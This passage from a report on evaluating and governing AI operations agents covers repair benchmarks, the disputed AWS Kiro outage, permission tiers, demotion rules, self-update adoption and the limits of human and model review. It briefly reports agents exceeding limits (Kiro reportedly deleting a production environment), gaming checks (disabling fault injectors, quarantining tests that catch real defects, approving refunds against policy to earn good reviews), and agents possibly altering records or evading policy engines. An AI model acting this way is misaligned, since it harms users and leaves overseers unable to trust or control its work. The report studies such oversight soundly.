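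SREGym checks whether the fault is gone and whether the application has recovered, using the success of user requests as well as the state of the servers. It also hides the software that causes the faults. In the older benchmarks, an agent could switch that software off and end the symptoms without repairing anything. In six of ITBench's 36 reliability scenarios, a tool produces symptoms such as dropped network traffic with no underlying defect, so stopping the tool is the only possible repair.

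The table gives results without added distractions. "Both" means that the agent repaired the fault and also diagnosed it correctly in the same run.

| Agent and model | Older problems: repaired | Older problems: both | New kinds of failure: repaired | New kinds of failure: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.3% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.6% | 60.8% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
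| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66.7% | 57.8% | 41.0% | 15.4% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 46.1% | 27.5% | 12.8% | 10.3% |

Agents with strong models now repair most of the older problems, even under a stricter check. These results are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because the models, the checks and the set of problems all changed. The new kinds of failure include disk faults and several faults at once, but only 13 problems cover them, with three runs each, so differences of a few points mean little.

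On the new failures, about 70% of the successful repairs by STRATUS with Sonnet and 62% of those by Claude Code came with a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied a common remedy without understanding the cause. In other runs it noticed that the failure had persisted and kept trying other fixes until the system recovered.

Across the agents, repairs succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs with a correct diagnosis, compared with 22% to 62% of runs with a wrong one. But a working repair doesn't confirm the agent's explanation, so a reviewer still has to check the stated cause.

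SREGym grades each diagnosis using a language model that answers nine yes-or-no questions about it. In a sample of 100, the model agreed with a human expert 95 times, so the diagnosis scores are fairly reliable. They are less direct than the repair scores, which come from the running system.

Two kinds of failure were especially hard to diagnose. When the benchmark made a disk return occasional errors, STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application in all six runs and never proposed checking the disk. In the other kind, a brief overload sets off a failure that sustains itself. One application gave up on each request after 50 milliseconds and retried it up to 30 times, so a brief shortage of processing power produced a flood of retries that kept the servers overloaded after the shortage ended. Agents usually noticed the retry setting or the limited capacity, but never identified both. A repair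 may also appear to work until traffic rises again, so the check has to continue long enough to detect a relapse.

Clark and colleagues also added unrelated disturbances, such as a pod that crashes and recovers by itself. Every agent then diagnosed fewer faults correctly. All of them tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, and some dismissed evidence of the real cause because it did not fit their explanation. The disturbances reduced the share of all problems that STRATUS with Sonnet repaired from 78.5% to 61.1%, but barely changed Claude Code's repair rate.

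Some recent scores under the ITBench name don't measure repair. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* gives agents saved data from past incidents and has them identify which components contributed to the failure. The agents change nothing, so a high score is evidence only about diagnosis.

### GuardedAct

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, a system designed to predict the damage before the agent acts, whereas STRATUS measures it afterward. GuardedAct takes a diagnosis, a map of which services depend on each other, and recent telemetry. A language model then proposes a ranked list of repairs from five types: restarting a service, draining it (letting it finish its current work without taking on more), shifting traffic elsewhere, limiting the rate of requests, and rolling back a configuration.

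GuardedAct tries each proposal in a simplified copy of the system that replays the last five minutes of telemetry. It counts a service as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. The blast radius is

B = Σ (w × p)

where w is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the fraction of the simulated minute for which the service is degraded. The sum covers services up to three steps away from the one the action targets. Suppose a restart of the shop's price service would degrade checkout (w = 1) for 12 seconds, product pages (w = 0.8) for 6 seconds and order history (w = 0.1) for 30 seconds. Its blast radius is 1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.33.

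GuardedAct then combines this with how easily the team could reverse the action:

Rollback confidence = 1 − (B / largest B among the candidates) × (1 − reversibility)

An action with a score of at least 0.6 runs automatically, and anything lower goes to a person. A configuration rollback has a reversibility of 0.90, so even with the largest blast radius on the list, it scores 1 − 1 × 0.10 = 0.90 and runs. A restart has a reversibility of 0.10, so with half the largest blast radius, it scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55 and goes to a person.

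The threshold of 0.6 translates into a limit for each type of action:

| Action | Reversibility | Runs automatically if its blast radius is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | No limit |
| Rate limiting | 0.45 | 73% of the largest |
| Traffic shifting | 0.30 | 57% of the largest |
| Draining | 0.20 | 50% of the largest |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% of the largest |

A configuration rollback therefore always runs, even if the earlier configuration points to a database server that the shop has since switched off. Even then, the score could not fall below 0.90 if the simulation predicted that every service would fail.

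The other limits depend on the other proposals on the list. If the restart has a blast radius of 0.33 and the largest is 0.66, the restart scores 0.55 and a person reviews it. If the model adds a more drastic proposal with a blast radius of 1.32, the restart's score rises to about 0.78 and it runs automatically, although the restart itself is unchanged. With only one candidate, the ratio of its blast radius to the largest is always 1, so even a harmless restart needs review.

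The scores don't depend on the absolute size of the blast radius. If every candidate action became ten times as damaging, all the scores would stay the same. GuardedAct labels each action as low, medium or high risk by comparing it with 50 past incidents, but the published rule for running an action doesn't use the label. A fixed limit on damage would solve this. For example, the shop could require approval for any action that might interrupt checkout for more than 30 seconds, whatever its score.

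The reversibility values are uncertain as well. They come from 30 recovery records that people labelled by hand, an average of six for each type of action. Each type has a single value, so restarting a web server that stores nothing gets the same 0.10 as restarting a database in the middle of a write.

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on one demonstration application, repeating each of five kinds of fault 100 times. Collateral damage is the share of previously unaffected services that got worse after the repair.

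| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Collateral damage | Average recovery time | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Model limited to five types of action | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

Limiting the types of action reduced the damage considerably. GuardedAct reduced it further, but it sent 35% of actions to a person, and the paper does not explain who reviewed them or what the reviewers decided. The reported times also seem to leave out the wait for approval. The simulation added 8.2 seconds per action, which accounts for nearly all of the 8.8-second difference between GuardedAct and the method above it. If those actions had each waited even two minutes for approval, the average time per action would have risen by about 42 seconds.

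Some of the recoveries may also be false. The test counted a service as healthy after three good readings ten seconds apart. One of the five faults was a memory leak, and none of the five actions fixes leaking code. A restarted service would pass this check while still leaking memory.

Two of the paper's results are hard to reconcile. With the threshold at 0.3, only 5% of actions went to a person and 94% of trials recovered. Removing the gate should change little, since only that 5% of actions would newly run without review. Yet the paper reports that recovery without the gate was 14 to 20 points lower than with the full system. Until another team repeats the experiment, the paper's most useful lesson is probably the system's design, which separates proposing a repair from authorizing it. That design doesn't protect against a wrong diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that an action targeting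 the wrong service can look safe in the simulation and still run.

### Repairs in production

Several operators have reported using such agents on live systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, describes XiHe, which assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find a cause by 25.8%. Another agent, KRCA, cut diagnosis time by 77.3% over six months. A third, DualLane, still had an agent-induced error rate of 7.1% after more than a year. The review notes that every production report came from the operator that built the agent, and that nobody has independently repeated the results.

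Much of this evidence concerns diagnosis, which changes nothing in the running system. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that an agent should get a higher level of authority only after tests at that level show recovery with acceptable side effects. By that standard, even a long record of good diagnoses would not qualify an agent to restart a database.

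### The AWS interruption and Kiro

The best-known dispute over an agent's actions in a live cloud service concerns an Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage in December 2025. According to Reuters, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that a system used by customers was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and that AWS never published its internal report on the incident.

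Amazon disputes the cause. In its published reply, it attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions), and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. The Decoder reports that the region is in mainland China and that, according to Amazon, the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

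The accounts also differ on the second of the two incidents that the *Financial Times* reported. Amazon first said that it had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then in its published reply called the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false. Amazon's two statements could both be true if something happened outside AWS.

Amazon's explanation and the press account of the deletion are compatible. An overly broad role would explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. In its reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief without giving its length, and does not address whether Kiro deleted anything. The public reports don't establish what Kiro was trying to fix, or whether a smaller change would have been enough.

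It is also unclear whether anyone approved the action. An AWS spokesperson, quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, said that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless users configure it differently. Either somebody approved the action or somebody had changed the default, and the fault to correct depends on which happened. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which could catch an unsafe action by a person or an agent.

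Amazon also told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing that claim would require knowing how many comparable changes were made with and without agents, and how many of each went wrong. Amazon has not published those figures, or a record of what Kiro proposed and who approved it.

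## Using results to change the agent and its permissions

Amazon's peer review rule limits what an engineer or an agent can do in production without a second opinion. An organisation can also respond to a bad decision by changing the agent's prompt, tools or model. One bad decision can justify a better prompt or a tighter rule, but letting an agent act without approval requires evidence from many decisions.

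### Choosing what to change

Suppose the online shop's agent restores release 429 after the `delivery_price` column has been removed, and every checkout fails. The decision record may support a different fix from the obvious one, which is to add a line to the prompt telling the agent to check the database first.

| What the review finds | Change that addresses it |
|---|---|
| The agent had no way to look up the earliest safe release | Give it a tool that returns the release number |
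| The agent looked up the number and ignored it | Make the rollback command refuse earlier releases |
| An engineer forgot to update the number after the schema change | Have the pipeline update it automatically |
| The number was right, and the rollback failed for a reason nobody could have foreseen | Leave the agent alone and improve the rollback test |

A command that refuses unsafe releases works every time, while a model may overlook an instruction in a long prompt.

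The fault may also lie with another team. Thoughtworks' *An operating model for enterprise AI agent reliability* describes an agent that answered insurance analysts' questions about medical claims. Asked for hospital readmission rates, it returned a figure that covered the wrong group of patients, used an outdated list of diagnosis codes and included data from a period that started a year too early. The evaluation missed all three errors because the query ran and the answer looked plausible. The investigators traced part of the problem to old definitions in the data the agent relied on, which a new prompt would not have corrected.

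A change to the agent is itself a release and can make things worse. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* recommends keeping versions of prompts and practising restoring an earlier agent. Teams that never practise may discover during an incident that the old prompt doesn't match the current tools. Harness, which sells software delivery tools, commissioned a survey of 700 technology professionals at large companies in July 2026. The survey found that canary releases were far less common for changes to agents than for changes to code.

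### Regression tests from incidents

A regression test checks that a fixed fault does not return. The shop builds one from the failed rollback by replaying the recorded inputs with each new version of the agent. The test should fail only if the agent tries to restore a release that can't use the current table, because several other responses would be acceptable, such as switching off a feature flag or calling an engineer.

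One run is not enough to judge an agent, because an agent that chooses well 90% of the time has a 90% chance of passing one run but only a 35% chance of passing ten in a row. Splunk's *How to Build an Agent Evaluation Framework for Production AI* reports that Agent S3, an agent that operates a computer, completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts when using GPT-5, but only about 36% in all ten.

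The shop should also vary the details of the test. Otherwise, adding "never restore release 429" to the prompt would be enough to pass, but would not help with release 512. Researchers at Princeton University recommend renaming fields, changing the order of responses and introducing faults.

Tests drawn only from incidents can also make an agent too cautious. Most incidents follow an action that went wrong, and few teams open an investigation because an agent held a good release for a day. An agent that held everything would do well on tests that contain only harmful releases. The shop should add good releases the agent should promote, including some it once held needlessly.

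Once the team has used a test to improve the agent's prompt, passing that test is weak evidence that the agent will handle new cases well. The team therefore needs a separate set of decisions, which whoever edits the prompt hasn't seen, to judge whether the agent should have more authority.

### The four tiers

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, published in August 2025, proposes granting that authority in four stages:

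| Tier | What the agent may do | Example | Requirement for the next tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Make recommendations | Suggest why a test failed | 85% accuracy over 30 decisions |
| T1 | Act after a person approves | Propose a rollback | 90% agreement with approvers over 50 actions |
| T2 | Act alone within narrow limits | Roll back a canary with up to 20% of traffic | 95% success over 100 deployments, with no policy violations |
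| T3 | Act alone more widely, with a kill switch and continuous audit | Promote a release | None |

The paper's policy engine enforces hard and soft rules. Hard rules always apply. For example, the agent can never deploy software with a known critical vulnerability. Breaking a soft rule, such as a 150-millisecond limit on response time, produces a warning, and the release continues more slowly. The team stores the rules with the application's code and reviews changes to both in the same way.

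A hard rule can still allow a bad release if its limit is too loose. One such rule blocks a promotion if the canary's error rate is more than 2% above the old version's. If 2% means percentage points, the rule would have let the shop promote release 412, whose canary failed 1.9% of checkouts compared with 0.4% for the old version, a difference of only 1.5 points.

GitLab, which sells a delivery platform, describes a similar ladder in *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI*, with an added step in which the agent prepares a change but does not apply it. GitLab advises teams to decide before a trial what counts as success and what a success would allow. It cautions that a trial in which the agent only makes recommendations gives little evidence of whether it can carry out changes safely.

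Many teams already work at roughly the middle tiers. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* reports a May 2026 survey by theCUBE Research of 330 IT professionals who use AI in decisions about networks. About 60% let AI recommend actions that a person then triggered, while 28.5% allowed autonomous action.

The evidence for the four-tier proposal is a case study of one web application, whose agent spent two weeks at T0, two at T1 and four at T2. The results are at least partly simulated, and the paper's table and text disagree on more than the agent's accuracy. The change failure rate falls from 8.5% to 5.9% in the table and from 9.8% to 6.1% in the text. The policy engine blocked one violation according to the table and none according to the text. Both final failure rates mean that about 94% of releases succeeded, so the agent would not have qualified for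 T3 if the 95% requirement refers to releases that do not fail.

### Testing the thresholds

The promotion requirements rely on small samples, although they look demanding. An agent needs at least 26 correct recommendations out of 30 to reach 85%. The intervals below use the Wilson formula.

| Promotion | Lowest passing result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| T0 to T1 | 26 of 30 | 70% to 95% |
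| T1 to T2 | 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| T2 to T3 | 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |

An agent that is right 80% of the time has about a 26% chance of getting at least 26 of 30 right. If the shop retests that agent until it passes, the agent has about a 69% chance of passing within four separate batches. The test can also hold back a good agent, since one that is right 90% of the time fails a single batch about 18% of the time.

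A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie above 85%. The agent would then have to get every recommendation right if there were 30, but could make 20 mistakes if there were 200. The shop should also set the number of attempts in advance.

Passing T1 depends on agreement with approvers, so a pass, like a low override rate, may only mean that the reviewer was inattentive. At T2, the agent must have no violations in 100 deployments, but even then a true violation rate of almost 3% would be plausible. It is also unclear from the proposal whether an action that the policy engine blocks counts as a violation. It probably should, because the agent tried to break the rule.

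The sample must also cover the kind of decision the agent would be allowed to make, since fifty rollbacks of text changes are poor evidence about database changes. The shop could give the same agent a different permission tier for each kind of decision, with stricter requirements where mistakes are harder to reverse.

Many organisations may lack the data for any such test. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports that Splunk, which sells monitoring tools, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals. Of these, 62% frequently relied on agents to find out why systems had failed, and more than half had no way to measure whether the agents were right.

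### When an agent should lose authority

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* sets requirements for moving an agent up a tier but none for moving it down. It includes a kill switch for emergencies and warns that an agent's performance may decline as the software and its traffic change. Without a rule for demotion, an agent could keep authority it earned under conditions that no longer exist.

A new model version is the clearest reason for demotion. If the shop's agent reached T2 with model build 5.2, its record is only indirect evidence about build 5.3. The new model may be better on average but worse at recognising an incompatible database. The shop could return the agent to T1, run the regression tests, replay recent decisions with both builds and have people examine the cases where the decisions differ. It would restore T2 after a fresh sample of approved actions. A substantial change to the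 prompt, tools or kind of work should also lead to a new check.

The supplier may update a model without the shop noticing. IBM's *Agentic drift* recommends running regression tests regularly to catch such changes. The shop could also ask the supplier for a fixed model version.

Demotion based on audits needs a threshold that allows for chance. Suppose the shop audits 20 random decisions a week:

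| Rule | Chance of demoting an agent that is wrong 5% of the time | Chance of demoting an agent that is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Demote after two or more errors | 26% | 93% |
| Demote after four or more errors | 1.6% | 59% |

The first rule would demote a satisfactory agent about once a month, while the second would often take two weeks or more to detect a serious decline. A cautious team might use the first rule for database changes and the second for text corrections. If the agent alters its own decision record or tries to get around the policy engine, the team should demote it without waiting to measure a rate.

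Somebody also needs the authority to make the change. In the Splunk survey, 38% of respondents said their organisation had not decided which team was responsible for a misbehaving agent.

The number of demotions is a poor measure of how well an organisation runs its agents. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports that Sinch, which sells customer messaging services, surveyed more than 2,500 business leaders and found that 74% had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. The share was 81% among those who said their safeguards were fully mature. Sinch attributes the difference to better monitoring, which is plausible, although those organisations may also have run more agents.

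### Agents that adopt their own updates

Some agents propose changes to themselves, for instance by rewriting their prompts after a failure. A person or program then has to decide which changes to keep. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, from November 2026, simulates this decision to show what happens when the evaluator is too generous. The simulation uses random numbers in place of test scores and involves no real agent.

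It covers 3,000 campaigns per condition, each with ten proposed updates. Each update is equally likely to be helpful or harmful. A helpful update raises the true average score by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a harmful one lowers it by 0.10. The goal is to adopt only updates with a true gain of at least 0.05. The evaluator, which in practice might be a model judge, can overrate the gain from every update by a fixed amount.

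The naive rule subtracts a margin for chance from the gain the evaluator reports and adopts the update if at least 0.05 remains. If the evaluator overrates updates by 0.25, a harmful update appears to gain 0.15 and passes. A larger sample does not help, because it reduces chance error but not the evaluator's bias. The rule adopted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns whether the sample size was 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000. About three campaigns in 3,000 would be expected to contain no harmful updates, so the rule adopted a harmful update in practically every campaign that had one.

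The naive rule adopted no harmful updates when the evaluator overrated updates by only 0.10, because a harmful update then appeared to bring no improvement.

The evidence-based rule uses a second sample to measure how generous the evaluator is. Both the evaluator and a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of experts, score this sample, and the rule subtracts the difference:

Corrected gain = g − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − b − √(8 ln(1/e) / m)

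- g is the average gain that the evaluator reports over n comparisons.
- b is the average amount by which the evaluator overrates the gain, measured over m separate comparisons.
- e is the accepted chance of error for each of the two estimates.

The square roots are margins that allow for chance variation. For a harmful update, g is about 0.15 and b is about 0.25, so the corrected gain is about −0.10 even before subtracting the margins. The rule also makes e smaller for each successive update, so the chance of ever adopting a bad one stays below 5% no matter how many updates the agent proposes.

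The evidence-based rule adopted no harmful updates in any of the nine main conditions. But with samples of 5,000, the smallest size, it adopted only 52.6% to 76.2% of the helpful ones, while the naive rule adopted them all. By the tenth update, the evidence-based rule's two margins add up to about 0.18, which leaves a true gain of 0.25 only just above the limit. With samples of 20,000 or more, it adopted every helpful update. The paper does not explain the spread at 5,000, which is odd because the rule subtracts the evaluator's bias and should perform about equally well whatever that bias is.

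The rule also protects abilities that an update is not meant to improve. It requires the shop to compare each update with both the current version of the agent and a fixed earlier one. If the shop compared each version only with the one before and allowed a loss of one percentage point each time, twenty updates could add up to a loss of 20 points without any single update breaking the rule. Replacing the fixed version requires a separate test, and any loss allowed in that test counts towards the total.

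These guarantees depend on the second sample being representative. In another test, the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25 on the main sample but by only 0.05 on the second, and the evidence-based rule then adopted harmful updates in all 3,000 campaigns. This could happen in the shop if experts checked the agent's work on simple text changes while the agent was changing how it handled databases. The method also assumes that the cases are independent, that the trusted procedure is sound, and that anyone who revises an update after seeing its results collects fresh samples. The paper recommends separate hard limits for rare disasters.

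The method may require too many comparisons to be practical for many decisions. Under the paper's conservative formula, detecting a true gain 0.10 above the limit, with three things to test, takes about 17,000 evaluator comparisons and 68,000 trusted ones per test for the first update alone. At 20 minutes each, the trusted comparisons for one test would take experts more than 22,000 hours. The method is more practical where a program can supply the trusted answer, for example by checking a delivery price against the carrier's list.

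### Tuning an agent on a measure

The simulation keeps the evaluator's bias constant from the start, but in practice tuning can create that bias. Suppose the shop tries three prompts for a month each and plans to keep the one with the lowest change failure rate.

| Prompt | Releases | Failed releases | Change failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Examine payment changes more carefully | 200 | 6 | 3% |
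| Release every small text correction separately | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |

The third prompt scores best because it adds 200 harmless releases to the total, which halves the failure rate, but customers experience as many failures as before. The second prompt scores worse, even though it prevented four failures. Nobody intended this result, and the agent doesn't need to understand the measure for it to happen. If the shop keeps whichever version scores best, it will favour any change that improves the score, including those that do nothing for customers.

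An agent can also affect its score through repairs. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* describes an agent that opens pull requests after incidents, sometimes to quarantine a test (stop its failures from blocking releases). This is useful if the test is flaky, but if the test has caught a real defect, quarantining it lets the defect through and raises the share of successful pipeline runs.

Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, relaying a CNBC report, describes a similar problem in customer service, where IBM found an agent approving refunds against company policy. Customers who got refunds left good reviews, and the agent had begun to favour decisions that led to good reviews.

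The shop can make this harder by choosing a measure that the agent can't improve just by rearranging its work, such as failed orders per 10,000 customers. It should also keep at least one measure out of the tuning. If the change failure rate halves while failed orders stay the same, the shop should look at how the agent achieved the improvement before giving it more authority. Random audits help for the same reason, as long as the shop doesn't tune the agent on the auditors' scores.

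### How much authority organisations grant

Most available figures on unreviewed changes come from surveys. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the latest published wave of a VentureBeat survey, which had 140 respondents in August 2026. Among those whose organisations use autonomous agents, 32% already allowed certain low-risk production changes based on automated evaluation alone, and 24% were building towards it. The combined share fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, while the share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

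The actual change may have been smaller. Each wave surveyed a different, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members, and more of the August group had the final say over AI purchases. The decline was also large among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. But reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which suggests the two groups differed in other ways. About 118 of the August respondents used autonomous agents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

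In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before deployment had seen an agent or AI feature pass internal evaluations and then fail customers within the past year. One case among many agents is enough to count, so this figure is not a failure rate. It does show that passing an internal evaluation is often not enough evidence to justify removing human review.

Organisations do not always become more cautious after such failures. In the July wave of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, according to a summary, organisations whose evaluations had proved unreliable were the most likely to remove people from the process. This may be because they used agents more, which would give them both more failures and more reason to automate.

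The Harness survey found a similar gap between confidence and controls. Of the organisations surveyed, 74% were confident that their tests would catch a failure affecting production, but only 19% had a gate that automatically blocked every bad release. About 80% of the confident organisations had no such gate.

In August, VentureBeat asked survey respondents which single investment in reliability would grow most over the next year. Thirty percent chose human review, 26% production monitoring and 21% automated evaluation. The difference between the first two is small enough to be chance.

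## Why validation is hard to scale

More of VentureBeat's respondents expected growth in human review than in any other reliability investment, but agents can increase their output much faster than a company can find and train reviewers. If the online shop's agents produce 400 changes a day and a person spends 15 minutes on each, the shop needs 100 hours of review a day, or 20 developers who can each spare five hours.

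### Reviewers and queues

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, expresses the limit on review as V × L ≤ C. V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time one review takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L stays above C, either unreviewed outputs pile up or reviewers spend less time on each one.

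Delays start well before that point. Consider a simple queue with one reviewer, in which changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others. The average wait before a review begins is

Wait = u / (1 − u) × average review time

where u is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's available time that reviews take up.

| Utilisation | Average wait, in review times | Average wait if a review takes 15 minutes |
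|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 15 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 1 hour |
| 90% | 9 | 2.25 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 4.75 hours |
| 99% | 99 | 24.75 hours |

A 19% increase in the number of changes raises a reviewer's utilisation from 80% to 95%. The wait for review then grows sharply, because a busy reviewer has few quiet periods in which to catch up. Changes would wait less if twenty reviewers shared one queue, but the wait would still rise steeply near full capacity.

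Data from several vendors are consistent with such a bottleneck. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports on 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations, collected by LinearB, which measures developers' productivity. Agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long for review as others. ETN attributes part of the delay to missing ownership, since nobody may be responsible for getting an agent's change reviewed, so the wait doesn't only reflect a lack of time.

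CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) found that the median team's activity rose by 15% on feature branches, where developers work on changes before merging them, but fell by 7% on the main branch. In October, *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reported that main-branch success rates had recovered. But the number of feature-branch workflows active on a typical day had grown by 40% since the first quarter, and most teams were not delivering faster.

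### What the surveys show

The JetBrains survey published in October 2026 points the same way. Pogorelec reports that teams using AI said the volume of generated changes slowed reviews and made reliability hard to assess, but doesn't give the share that said so. JetBrains (2026) invited readers of its blog to take part and offered a prize draw, so respondents were also self-selected. The survey therefore shows that some teams have the problem, but not how common it is.

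LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, ran a survey sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 45% of the 377 engineers and leaders surveyed called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivery. Inc. Russia adds that 82% said people still checked most or all AI-written code by hand, but 58% said reviewers understood only its general intent. Only 22% tracked defects found after release, so most could not tell whether this level of review was enough.

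People verify 69% of agents' decisions, according to *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026), a survey commissioned by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring tools. The 919 respondents were senior leaders at large organisations, and their answers covered uses from IT operations to customer service, so the figure is not specific to software releases.

The meaning of the 69% figure is also unclear. The report describes it as a share of decisions in one place and as "more than two-thirds of respondents" in another. Only 47% of respondents listed human review of outputs among their validation methods. If nobody at the other organisations verified any decisions, the average share of decisions verified could not exceed 47%. Some leaders may have counted looser forms of supervision as verification.

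*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. This independent figure supports the general picture, though not the exact percentage.

### How well people find errors

A person who reviews every change may still miss faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code on some tasks and on others introduced either a defect that made the checks fail or a silent one that passed them.

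Participants readily noticed faulty work when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects and still felt highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and some found evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. For the shop, a generic check might be opening the checkout page to see that it loads. Checking the delivery price would require comparing it with the carrier's price.

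In interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people checked less after an agent had repeatedly done well. This is sensible if the agent is reliable, but reviewers may then be least attentive when a rare fault occurs. The experiment compared kinds of failure, not workloads, so it doesn't show how quickly detection declines as the number of changes grows.

In real projects, reviewers have written fewer comments per line of code as AI use has spread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed pull requests with traces of AI use less often than those without, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for pull requests with traces of AI use and to 46% for the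 rest.

The decline in the second group suggests that reviewers did not simply take less care over AI-written code, although AI may have written some of those pull requests without leaving a trace. Comment counts are also only a rough measure of attention, because changes with more routine code need fewer comments per line and reviewers may leave minor remarks to an AI tool.

Reviewer fatigue may be part of why validation is hard to scale. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said a heavier review burden led to fatigue and to shallow or missed reviews. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests can make approval reflexive, long before any failure reveals the problem.

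Review can also weaken when reviewers are alert and careful. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of reviewers who check a draft only if its risk of error justifies the time. When the queue is long, time spent on one draft delays all the others, so reviewers check only the riskier drafts. The shop's reviewer might normally read any change with at least a 2% chance of a fault, but only those above 5% on a busy day. In the model, this threshold rises when an agent starts to produce more risky changes, which is also when more changes deserve attention. This result is theoretical, and a real team could respond by adding reviewers.

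Suppose the shop grows from 40 changes a day to 400, with 5% of them faulty throughout, and reviewers catch 70% of the faults at first but only 50% at the higher volume. The number of faults they miss rises from 0.6 a day to 10. Quality control may still look better, because the number they catch rises from 1.4 a day to 10.

### Language models as judges

Many teams use a model judge, a language model that grades the agent's work. The judge typically receives the original request, the changed code and a list of criteria, and returns a verdict with reasons. Some judges can also run the code and write their own tests.

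In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three judges of this kind on 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but stronger tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The judges could read and run the code but had no access to the internet, the stronger tests or the official fix. Each judged every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering.

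| Judge | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 8.6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3.2 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 0.5 cents |

The costs are averages over the three effort levels. At these prices, judging the shop's 400 changes would cost about $35 a day with Opus and $2 with Haiku, far less than 100 hours of a developer's time. High effort helped, although for Sonnet the improvement could have been due to chance. The best setting still accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Across all settings, the judges also rejected about 9% of the correct ones.

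In the benchmark data, about 17% of the Django patches that passed the ordinary tests failed the stronger ones. If the shop's changes were similar, 67 of the 400 would be wrong. A judge as good as Opus at high effort would accept 30 of these and reject 37, and it would also reject about 29 sound changes. At 15 minutes per change, a developer would need 16.5 hours to review the rejected changes, compared with 100 hours to review all 400, but 9% of the accepted changes would still be wrong.

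These patches had already passed one set of tests, which made them hard to judge, so a judge may catch more of the obvious mistakes that reach it in practice. All of the patches came from one well-known project. Opus tended to accept wrong patches when it had memorized the official fix in training, which would not happen with the shop's private code. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose product uses an AI reviewer, so they had little reason to make such reviewers look weak.

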